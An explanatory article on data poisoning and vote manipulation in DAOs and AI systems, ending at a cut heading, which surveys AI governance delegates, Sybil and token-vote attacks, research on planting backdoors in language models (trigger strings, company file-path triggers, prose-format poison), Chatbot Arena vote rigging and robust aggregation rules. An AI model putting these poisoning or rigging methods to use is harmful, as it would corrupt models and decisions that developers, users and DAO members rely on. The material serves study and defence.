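# Data poisoning and vote manipulation in decentralised systems that use AI

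## Where data and votes enter a decentralised decision

A decentralised system is one in which many independent parties supply data, computing or votes and no single party decides. Some of these systems train an AI model on records or model updates from outside contributors. Others manage shared funds. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) hold the funds and apply the rules, which members can change by voting. Such systems often let people join without proving who they are, which makes them vulnerable to two related kinds of abuse. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how a model behaves. Vote manipulation means gaining influence over a decision through false accounts, bought votes or misleading information. The two overlap when a DAO lets an AI model advise or vote on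 proposals, because anyone who can distort the model's output then has some influence over the vote.

### From proposal to execution

DAOs run lending services such as Aave, exchanges such as Uniswap, and networks such as Arbitrum, which processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Their members hold a governance token, a tradable token that usually carries one vote. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, describe the usual course of a decision:

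1. An eligible member submits a proposal.
2. Members debate it in a public forum.
3. Token holders vote, often on Snapshot, a website that collects votes without recording each one on the blockchain.
4. The proposal passes if it reaches its quorum, the minimum number or weight of votes it needs to be valid, and wins enough approval.
5. Programs on the blockchain carry out the result.
6. In some DAOs, members then have a period in which to appeal or leave before the result becomes final.

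Many DAOs also set a timelock, a compulsory delay between the vote and the execution of its result. Realms, a service for running DAOs on the Solana blockchain, calls this the hold-up time and lets anyone trigger the transaction once it ends.

A small decision at Arbitrum shows the path in practice. In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research group that votes there, proposed cutting the voting power that the DAO had lent to one participant. The timetable allowed a week each for forum discussion and the Snapshot vote. According to the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, holders of a little over 3% of the eligible tokens took part, the cut won, and a group that handles transactions for the DAO sent 6.9 million ARB (Arbitrum's token) back to the treasury. People carried out the transfer, so someone could still have refused, but when a program does it,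 only the timelock leaves time to reconsider.

Turnout is usually low. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, cites research in which average participation was 6.3% and the top tenth of voters held 76.2% of the voting power. It also cites a study of more than 370 proposals at Uniswap and the lending service Compound, in which as few as three to five voters could settle most votes. A holder with enough tokens or stake to change the outcome of a vote alone, or nearly alone, is called a whale.

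Many token holders never vote themselves. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, explain that this is usually because studying a proposal takes work and one holder's vote will rarely change the result. One solution is for holders to delegate their votes. Arbitrum had around 240,000 delegates in March 2025, according to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, and a delegate's voting power is the sum of their own tokens and those others have assigned to them. But delegates also need an incentive to study proposals. Beccuti and Schneider model delegates who care only about their pay and their effort. They prove that if opinion leans one way before anyone has studied the proposal, no payment rule makes honest voting strictly the best choice at every level of effort. Paying only the members of a sufficiently large winning side does work when all delegates put in equal effort,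 though dishonest voting patterns can remain stable under the same rule.

### Where AI joins the path

An AI delegate is an AI model that recommends or casts governance votes for a person or group. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, calls a personal AI delegate a "steward". AI delegates are attractive because a model can read every proposal, while most members, going by the figures above, read none.

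The mildest use of AI is summarising. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* lists tools the company had already built for Arbitrum, which summarise forum threads, gauge other delegates' mood, translate, suggest improvements to proposals and draft comments. The DAO-AI system of Capponi and colleagues goes further by recommending a vote and giving reasons, but it does not cast votes and has been used only on past proposals.

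Event Horizon then let each user create a voting agent that received a small share of the company's pool of voting power, voted according to the user's stated preferences, and accepted an override at any time. Arbitrum had lent the pool 7 million ARB for one year in September 2024 to bring more people into governance, and L2BEAT's proposal ranked Event Horizon as the 19th-largest delegate. Shreves reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that only 10 to 15 voters took part per proposal, against a target of 2,625 participants, and that the number rose to between 80 and 90 once AI agents did the voting.

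Nobody at Arbitrum had approved that substitution, and L2BEAT's proposal asked members either to approve it or to take the tokens back. Members kept the experiment but cut the delegation to 100,000 ARB. Several delegates objected more to the changed mandate than to bad votes. The same forum thread records that Event Horizon's own users cast 189 votes for the cut, 25 for no change and 3 for ending the delegation. Shreves writes that the delegation lapsed that September, but by then members had removed more than 98% of it.

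A second live case is Cybergov, which uses language models to vote automatically on referenda on Polkadot and Kusama, two linked blockchains. Its developer reports in *Cybergov V0* that the system won a place in Polkadot's official delegation programme. The application, *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, made abstention the default and listed public discussion among the models' inputs. Xia and colleagues say that none of the AI governance systems they discuss has run on a production DAO, but this applies only to the five research systems in their survey, not to the whole field.

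Managing funds is the least developed use. Realms' documentation explains how an agent can draft scheduled treasury payments as proposals, vote on them as a delegate, and trigger execution after the hold-up time. This shows that the software permits such use, but not how many DAOs have adopted it. Outside DAOs, Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026) reports a demonstration in Abu Dhabi at which agents bought coffee and paid one another without human approval. The day's transactions totalled just over $1,000.

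Suppliers of these tools have struggled. x23.ai, which provided AI summaries and tracked delegates across 29 DAOs, closed in September 2025, and Tally, whose voting software served more than 500 organisations, closed in March 2026. Shreves counts GovGPT, an assistant built with a one-off grant from the Optimism network, among the survivors. DAOs now use AI for advice, and a few have let it vote under close watch, but AI control of a DAO's treasury is still mostly a possibility described in documentation.

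### Training inputs and decision inputs

A training input is data, a rating or a model update that a model learns from. A decision input is information, such as a vote, price, proposal or forum post, that people or models use to make a particular decision.

A single forum post can influence an AI agent's votes through both retrieval and training. Event Horizon's agents looked posts up in a database that the company kept current, so a misleading post there could affect an agent's vote only if the agent retrieved it. The company also planned to fine-tune models, or train them further, to vote and argue like leading delegates. A post used in such training changes the model itself, so it can affect votes on unrelated proposals even after the post is deleted.

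An attacker can corrupt a model's training by planting records where its makers will collect them. In shared training, where many contributors each compute changes to one common model, an attacker can also send in a harmful update directly.

Decision inputs offer three more entry points: votes, text that a model reads at decision time, and oracles. The DAO-AI system, for example, takes in the proposal, the forum debate and its tone, the running tally of votes, and market data from the days around the vote. Programs on a blockchain cannot look up outside facts or prices themselves, so they depend on services called oracles to report them. A false report can move money without a vote. In February 2026, a misconfigured oracle at the lending service Moonwell priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Xia and colleagues report that programs then sold off borrowers' collateral in a cascade, and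 that the loss came to $1.78 million. The false price was a mistake, but an attacker who produced the same report on purpose would trigger the same response.

### What an attacker can bring

Three resources decide how much an attacker can do: the records they can insert, the identities they can create, and the money or stake they can commit. (Stake is money that a participant locks up as a condition of taking part, and may forfeit for misconduct.)

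Poisoned records are often easy to produce, since a forum post or product rating takes only the time to write it. Their influence depends on how many honest records are in the same collection and on whether anybody filters it.

When a system counts participants, one party can gain influence by posing as many of them, which is called a Sybil attack. This achieves little where each token carries one vote, because splitting tokens between accounts doesn't change their total weight. Quadratic voting limits the influence of large holders by giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. Under this system, 100 tokens yield 10 votes in one account but 100 votes when spread over 100 accounts. Event Horizon's pool had a similar weakness. It voted as a block, casting all its tokens for the winning option, and users could create their own agents. If each agent counted equally, about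 45 agents out of 90 would have been enough to direct 7 million ARB. Nobody is known to have tried this.

AI makes voting power harder to limit. Xia and colleagues suggest that a DAO should cap the share of voting power that AI agents hold, and find that no DAO does. Enforcing a cap would require distinguishing AI voters from human ones and one person's agents from another's, and no current technical standard guarantees that.

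Money has its most direct effect on token votes. Shreves repeats an estimate that when 15% of a token's supply votes, an attacker needs only about 7.65% of the supply to control the outcome. This assumes that the attacker's tokens are already among the 15%. If all the usual voters turn out against a newcomer, the newcomer needs more than 15% of the supply, about twice as much. The lower figure is still a fair guide when some of the usual voters stay away or they disagree with each other.

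Knowing how a system works reduces the effort or money an attack requires. An attacker who knows the quorum and the closing time can buy just enough votes, and one who knows which forum an AI delegate reads needs to post only there. The attacker may want general damage, such as a model that performs badly for everyone, a targeted outcome, such as one payment or one wrong answer, or a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A backdoor requires access to training inputs, while the other two aims can be pursued through either data or votes.

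| Entry point | Records | Identities | Money or stake | Useful knowledge | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records (training input) | The main resource: planted documents, labels or ratings | Helpful if the source limits each account | Little, unless contributors pay a deposit | Which sources the makers collect and how they filter | General damage, targeted outcome or backdoor |
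| Model updates (training input) | Altered updates, or poisoned data behind them | The main resource: more contributors under one hand | A deposit, where the system asks for one | The rule that combines updates; what others send | General damage, targeted outcome or backdoor |
| Votes (decision input) | A proposal, sometimes with a misleading description | Strong where heads count, weak where tokens count | The main resource: tokens bought or borrowed, or votes paid for | Quorum, usual turnout, closing time | Targeted outcome |
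| Oracle reports (decision input) | False reports | Several reporters, if the oracle combines many | Funds to move a market price, or stake to become a reporter | Which markets the oracle reads, and when | Targeted outcome |
| Text read at decision time (decision input) | The main resource: sometimes a single post | Accounts that feign wide support | Little, beyond any fee for proposing | What the model reads and how its operator instructs it | Targeted outcome |

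### Attack or self-interest

A large token holder that votes for whatever raises the value of its own holding is using the system as designed. People disagree about where such voting becomes an attack. After votes from a single address moved about $21 million out of BonkDAO's treasury in July 2026, Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* reported that the security researcher Taylor Monahan considered the definition of a governance attack "pretty subjective and loosely defined". An adviser to another crypto project asked, "isn't this just a functioning DAO?"

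The adviser's question rests on the view that a DAO's rules are whatever its programs enforce. On that view, a proposal with enough votes is valid whatever it does, and members who didn't vote are responsible for the outcome. The opposing view is that members pooled their money for a common purpose, and that the code is a tool for pursuing it. On this view, a majority that pays the treasury to itself has taken other people's property, even if every transaction was valid. The opposing view is stronger when the majority votes with borrowed tokens, because a borrower can vote and return the tokens without bearing much of the resulting fall in their price.

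Xia and colleagues cite a finding that the people who manage governance proposals earn returns 9.5% above the market around the time a proposal appears, which suggests that some trade on what they know. Sometimes members cannot see whose interests a vote serves. One DAO may hold another's tokens and vote with them, so that a single vote represents another organisation with its own internal politics. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (2026) documents cases on Ethereum that current governance tools do not adequately reveal, and warns that self-interested bodies can gain significant influence this way.

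One test for manipulation that avoids guessing at motives is whether the influence depends on something false, such as a forged record, an invented participant or a misleading description of a proposal. Poisoned training data and Sybil accounts always involve such a falsehood. A holder who openly buys tokens and votes for a plainly worded proposal does not rely on one, however much the other members lose by it, and the two views still differ on such votes.

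## How poisoned records change a trained model

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. For each record, the training program computes a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the answer in the record, and then changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. The calculation treats a planted record exactly like an honest one. If poisoned records make up a share ε of the data, training minimises a weighted average:

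total loss = (1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × poison loss

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) derives how far poison moves a model's parameters from the clean optimum, the values that best suit clean data. When the poisoned share of the data, ε, is small, the shift is roughly −ε × H⁻¹ × g. The slope of the poison loss at the clean optimum, g, gives the direction and strength of the poison's pull. The curvature of the clean loss, H, measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. The shift is proportional to ε, but the extra error on clean data grows with ε², so halving the poisoned share cuts that error to about a quarter.

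This result assumes smooth losses, and real language models deviate from it. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage scaled as a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They show in a simplified model that rare, influential examples can produce a non-integer exponent, but this explanation is still a hypothesis for language models.

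Halder and colleagues' formula suggests why a backdoor may need much less data than general damage does, although they did not study backdoors. Honest records almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to constrain how the model responds to it. H is nearly flat in the direction that changes this response, so even a tiny ε can produce a large shift.

### What the attacker must control

In label flipping, the attacker changes an input's label but not the input itself, for example by marking spam as legitimate mail. The attacker needs control over labels, which hired labellers have, as do contributors who submit examples and labels together. Honest labels on similar inputs counteract the false ones, so scattered flips achieve little unless they make up a sizeable share of the data. Flips work better when the mislabelled inputs share a distinctive feature. In *Homeopathic Learning*,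 Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. The classifier then read 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, but almost never did so without the patch.

In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. The attacker needs no control over labels and works through the choice or wording of the examples, so a reviewer who checks records one at a time will find nothing false. In a similar experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 600 requests from a user called Michael to name a bird, each answered with a real but now-obsolete name from an 1838 book. They added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names. When "Michael" later asked about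 unrelated subjects, the model answered in a 19th-century manner 71.9% of the time. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a more harmful variant, in which the planted answers contain only a word of agreement such as "Sure". After fine-tuning on a few of these, a model can produce harmful text.

To create a backdoor, an attacker must control some training records and have a trigger that will reach the finished model. The attacker can plant the trigger where the model will read it, or choose one that users will supply. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches. The first trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, and the second was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company would type during ordinary work.

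Attackers can also poison a model through preference ratings. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers. They then train a reward model to predict those choices, and train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker needs to control only some of the ratings. An attacker who also writes the prompts can include a trigger in them.

### The near-constant sample study

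Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data an attacker had to control. Large models train on so much text that even 0.1% of it would be an enormous amount to write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage was the right measure. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

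The team planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. To check whether the amount of clean text mattered, the team also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount. Three runs of every combination produced 72 models.

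A successful backdoor would make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded writing. No model learned the backdoor reliably from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250, and their perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

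Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further settings. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on, whether poison made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

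The main backdoor made the model write gibberish after a rare word, a crude association that no honest document contradicts. By contrast, a model biased towards one contractor's proposals must weigh arguments differently while still sounding reasonable, and honest records about that contractor would counteract the change. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier work found attacks on code or safety training harder than this one.

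The study also did not establish whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any material into the training data, because someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

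### Tests of 2026

Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% was poison, then used three further stages of clean training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the command to do this.

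With the company file path as the trigger and 0.1% poison, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. Clean later training did not remove the backdoor, and larger models kept more of it. But 0.1% of this corpus was about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare punctuation as the trigger, the largest model produced the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts. With the same trigger and the full 0.1%, the average was 10.5%. Since 2,500 is ten times the number of documents that had reliably produced gibberish, 250 is a poor guide to what an attacker would need for anything more elaborate.

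The wording of the poison mattered as much as its quantity. Some planted documents were sample conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, and others stated the rule in prose, like a manual or a note about a software change. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the prose documents succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the conversations on 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model the rule as a fact, and that nothing in later training corrects it. The prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like ordinary technical documentation.

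Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of a fixed amount of poison. In their digit experiment, adding the 9,000 clean images raised the share of patched digits that the classifier misread from 9.8% to 60.5%. In the bird experiment, clean examples raised the rate of 19th-century answers from 8.1% to 71.9%. They explain this with a simple regression model. When every training example contains both the task and the trigger, training cannot separate their effects, and the model tends to associate the odd behaviour with the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger lead the model to associate the behaviour with the trigger instead. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. Suspicious records could therefore appear harmless when tested on their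 own, even if the full collection would be harmful.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing for a biased judgement. The researchers first estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would end up in training data. In a large sample of crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. Software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments that the researchers inserted into saved copies, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final collection, which is feasible with automated posting. This is an estimate because the researchers posted nothing on live sites, and it doesn't account for every defence a site may have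 against bots.

The researchers then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured name in new comparisons. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without poison and 71.5% of the time when 0.1% of its training data was poisoned. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of this gap, leaving the poisoned model at 54.0% and the clean model at 51.3%. With only 0.001% poison, the largest model's preference still shifted by 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points after. Calculated from the model's training budget, this smaller dose was about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 gibberish documents contained.

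Fine-tuning thus removed more of the effect from larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained their backdoors better. The trigger may explain the difference, since ordinary fine-tuning conversations seldom contain one and so leave the model's response to it unchanged. The format may also explain it, because most of Graf and colleagues' poison was questions and answers, similar to the sample conversations that worked badly for Hu and colleagues. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations. Both also used smaller models than the 2025 study, so they cannot show whether its near-constant number holds above 13 billion parameters.

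### Ratings that anyone can supply

Most research on poisoned ratings concerns data that a developer collects privately. Rando and Tramèr, cited by Souly and colleagues, planted a backdoor by poisoning the comparisons used to train a reward model. Anyone can submit ratings to a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. These votes have the same form as the comparisons used in training.

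Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that a simple classifier can recognise a chosen model from the words in its answers with more than 95% accuracy. An attacker can then vote whenever that model appears. In simulations on past votes, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, or 3.5% of the votes it already had, and moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127, or 6.6%. Because the chosen model seldom came up, the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second.

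In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that attackers can improve a model's rank by voting in comparisons that don't include it. Chatbot Arena gives each model a score, chosen so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. The scores are fitted together, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. For instance, if the attacker's model is just behind a rival, a vote against that rival helps even when the attacker's model isn't in the comparison. Using about 1.7 million past votes, Min and colleagues found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 votes and full knowledge of which models were answering, their method raised the chosen model about 10 places, compared with 4 when they rigged only the comparisons that included it.

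Defences were only partly effective. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy, but an attacker can vary the votes. Min and colleagues' method still gained six places or more when results that contradicted the models' past records were discarded. Chatbot Arena already limited how fast people could vote, and it was adding logins and more checks for bots. It said in January 2025 that it knew of no real attempt at manipulation.

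Both studies measured rankings, and neither trained a model on the rigged votes. They show that a determined minority can shift an open collection of ratings with modest effort. A reward model trained on those ratings might shift by a different amount, because it learns which qualities of an answer people prefer rather than simply keeping a score for each competitor.

### Models trained on governance records

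None of these experiments trained a model to advise on governance or to vote, so applying them to DAOs is a matter of inference. The plainest case is a model trained on a forum archive. Suppose first that an attack needs 1% of the archive, and then that it needs 250 posts whatever the archive's size:

| Honest posts in the archive | Planted posts needed for a 1% share | Share that 250 planted posts make up |
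|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,101 | 0.025% |

If an attack's success depends on the percentage of posts that are poisoned, a forum becomes safer as it grows, because ten times as many honest posts means ten times as much work for the attacker. Growth gives no protection if the attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned posts. Where anyone may post, ten accounts that each post once a day would reach the required 250 in 25 days. On a small forum, though, the attacker needs more posts to reach the fixed number than to reach the percentage. With 10,000 honest posts, 250 is more than twice the number needed under a 1% rule.

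The figure of 250 is only illustrative. The documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, which is long for a forum post. At 200 tokens a post, the same amount of text would take 2,100 posts, or 210 days for the same ten accounts. If a filter lets through only one planted post in ten, the attacker must write ten times as many.

The attacker's goal affects which rule is the better guide. To make a model generally more willing to approve spending, an attacker has to outweigh every honest post about spending, so the share matters. To change how the model treats one name, the attacker has to outweigh only the honest posts that mention that name. Suppose 40 honest posts in an archive of 100,000 discuss a new contractor. An attacker who adds 250 favourable ones has supplied only 0.25% of the archive but 86% of the posts about the contractor. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and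 colleagues that is consistent with this, in which as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples gave chosen words and phrases a negative slant. The contractor's name could also serve as a backdoor trigger, since every proposal to pay the contractor would contain it.

When a model trains on past votes, an outsider cannot flip other people's labels, because the blockchain keeps an accurate record of who voted and how. The attacker can still cast votes meant as training examples, say by supporting a long run of uncontroversial proposals that all mention one organisation. This would be clean-label poisoning, since every recorded vote is real. Signed records would not expose it, because a signature can show who cast a vote but not why. The effect depends heavily on how the developer weights the votes. If each account counts as one example, many accounts with very few tokens could dominate the data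 without affecting any actual result. If the model learns only from leading delegates, as Event Horizon planned, the attacker must become or influence one, but each compromised delegate then supplies a large part of the data.

An AI delegate trained on one user's own messages is harder for strangers to poison, because they don't write the messages. They can still get text into the training data if it includes replies, quoted passages or forwarded proposals, or if they take over the user's account. Because a personal collection is small, a few planted messages can make up a large share of it. Fifty among 1,000 honest ones would be almost 5% of the data, compared with 0.1% or less in the experiments where researchers planted backdoors in language models trained from scratch. Fifty messages might still be too few to establish a trigger.

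Ratings may be the easiest of these inputs to corrupt. If a DAO let members rate an AI delegate's recommendations and trained the delegate on the results, an attacker could see which side each recommendation favoured and rate all of them accordingly. On Chatbot Arena, an attacker must first work out which model wrote an answer. Counting ratings by account would reward anyone who created false accounts, while weighting them by tokens would give large token holders the same influence over the delegate's training that they already have over votes.

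## Malicious contributors in shared training, and robust aggregation

In shared training, an attacker can send harmful updates directly instead of planting documents and hoping that a developer collects them. The usual defence is robust aggregation, which combines contributions so that a minority of bad ones can shift the result by only a limited amount.

### One round of shared training

Federated learning is shared training with a central server. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, describe a typical round:

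1. The server picks some of the contributors at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each contributor trains its copy for a few steps on its own data, which it keeps to itself.
3. Each contributor sends back an update, the difference between the model it ended with and the one it received.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and starts the next round.

An update contains one number for each parameter of the model. The server receives these numbers but not the data behind them, which appeals to hospitals and phone users who want to keep their records private. It also means the server cannot check whether an update came from real training. A Byzantine contributor is a participant who may send anything, including updates designed to do harm. The name comes from a computer science problem in which Byzantine generals must agree on a plan although some of them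 are traitors.

Averaging lets a single malicious contributor set the result to any value. Suppose ten contributors each send one number. Nine send values near 1 and the tenth sends −11. The average is about (9 − 11) / 10 = −0.2, which reverses the direction in which the model moves. To make the average roughly v, the attacker sends 10v − 9. Adding honest contributors doesn't help, because the attacker can send a more extreme number. The median, the middle of the sorted list, stays near 1 in this example.

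The server could cap the size of each update. With a cap of 2, the attacker's −2 would lower the average only to 0.7, but each extra account the attacker controlled would contribute another −2.

### Poisoned data and malicious updates

A contributor that poisons its own data and then trains on it correctly will produce a harmful update. A Byzantine contributor can send the same update directly, so it can do anything a data poisoner can. The converse is less obvious, because a data poisoner's updates must come from an actual set of records.

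*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two kinds of attack are equivalent under certain conditions. The proof concerns personalised federated learning, in which each participant has their own model and a penalty keeps it close to a common one. The main condition is a learning guarantee: a participant who supplies enough records consistent with some model must end up with a personal model close to it, whatever anyone else sends.

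An attacker can exploit this guarantee by working out which personal model would pull the common model to where malicious updates would have taken it. They then label many records as that personal model would and submit them. The guarantee ensures that the system learns the attacker's chosen model. The malicious updates also have to converge, since a fixed set of records can't imitate updates that keep changing.

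Under these conditions, a proof that no defence can stop malicious updates also applies to poisoned data. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) argues for studying robust aggregation even for systems whose members never exchange updates, citing the equivalence between malicious updates and poisoned data and later work on poisoning models trained on a single machine.

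In practice the two attacks are far from equal. Large neural networks have no such learning guarantee, and the attacker may need more records than they can submit. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) concentrate on malicious updates in *XFED* because, they say, data poisoning has so far done little to reduce the overall accuracy of models in federated learning. The equivalence is best read as a warning that accepting records and refusing updates doesn't by itself make a system safe.

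### Rules that replace the average

Let n be the number of contributors and f the number of Byzantine ones. The simplest robust rules deal with each parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle value of the n proposed changes to a parameter. For the trimmed mean, it drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. In the example above, with f = 1, the trimmed mean drops −11 and one honest value and returns about 1. Both rules can produce an update that nobody sent, because the middle value for one parameter may come from a different contributor than the middle value for another.

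The geometric median treats each update as a whole, as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all n updates. Each update pulls on it with the same strength at any distance, so an attacker gains little by sending an extreme update. There is no general formula for this point, so the server has to approximate it iteratively.

Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for the most typical update:

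1. For each update, find the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself.
2. Average the squared distances to them. This is the update's score.
3. Return the update with the lowest score.

In the example, the honest values have scores close to 0. The nine values nearest to −11 are −11 itself and eight honest values at a distance of 12, so its score is 128. Multi-Krum computes the same scores but returns the average of the m updates with the lowest scores, where m can be anything up to n − f.

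All five rules can tolerate any number of Byzantine contributors below half, if the server configures them for that number. No rule can tolerate half or more without extra information. If five contributors send 1 and five send −11, the server cannot tell from the numbers alone which five are honest.

### How far a minority can move the result

Tolerating a minority doesn't mean ignoring it. Bareilles and colleagues measure how far it can move the result with a single number, κ* (kappa star). Take an aggregation rule F, any list of n updates, and any group S of n − f of them, and compute:

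ratio = (squared distance from F's output to the mean of S) / (average squared distance of S's members from their own mean)

κ* is the largest value that this ratio can approach. The definition covers every possible S because the server doesn't know which n − f contributors are honest. A rule is robust if κ* is finite. For the ordinary average it is infinite, since one contributor can move the output any distance.

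No robust rule has a κ* below f / (n − 2f). In an example with ten contributors, eight send 0, two send 1, and the rule has to allow for two Byzantine contributors. The honest contributors might be the eight who sent 0, who agree perfectly, so the rule must return exactly 0 to keep the ratio finite. But the honest contributors might instead be the two who sent 1 and six of those who sent 0. Their mean is 0.25, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625. Their average squared distance from that mean is 0.1875. The ratio is one third, which equals 2 / (10 − 4).

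In the second case, the rule has discarded two honest people's updates because they resembled attackers' updates. A DAO that trained a model on its members' data could exclude the contributions of a language group or a region this way, since the rule detects only that a few updates differ from the rest.

The next table gives proven upper limits on κ* for 100 contributors. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) collects the formulas for the first three rules from earlier work. The formulas for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles and colleagues. Multi-Krum here averages n − f updates.

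| Rule | Upper limit on κ* | 10 Byzantine | 40 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 × ((n − f) / (n − 2f))² | 5.1 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 4 × ((n − f) / (n − 2f))² | 5.1 | 36 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f) / (n − 2f)² | 0.84 | 36 |
| Krum | 5.83 × (n − f) / (n − 2f) | 6.6 | 17.5 |
| Multi-Krum | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))² / (n − 2f) | 2.6 | 17.3 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | f / (n − 2f) | 0.125 | 2 |

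These are worst-case bounds, and some are probably loose, so the table can't be used to rank the rules. Finding exact values for the two medians and the trimmed mean is still an open problem. The table does show that every guarantee weakens quickly as the Byzantine share approaches half.

Engineers preferred Multi-Krum to Krum for years because it performed better in experiments, but nobody had proved that it was robust until Bareilles and colleagues did. Krum returns one contributor's update, so it keeps whatever is peculiar to that contributor's data. With 10 Byzantine contributors out of 100, its κ* is at least 1.2, almost ten times the lowest possible value. Multi-Krum averages many updates, which smooths out such peculiarities, and its κ* in the same case is between 0.5 and 2.6. The ranges overlap, so these results support the engineers' preference but don't fully prove it. When there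 are very few attackers, the improved limit applies only if Multi-Krum averages more than about 17% of the updates.

The proof of Multi-Krum's lower limit also shows how an attacker can exploit the rule. Suppose that of ten contributors, two honest ones send −1, six honest ones send 0, and two attackers send 0.99. Multi-Krum drops the two updates with the highest scores. These are the honest updates at −1, because the attackers' updates are slightly closer to the majority. The rule therefore returns about 0.25, although the honest mean is −0.25.

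### Guessing the number of attackers

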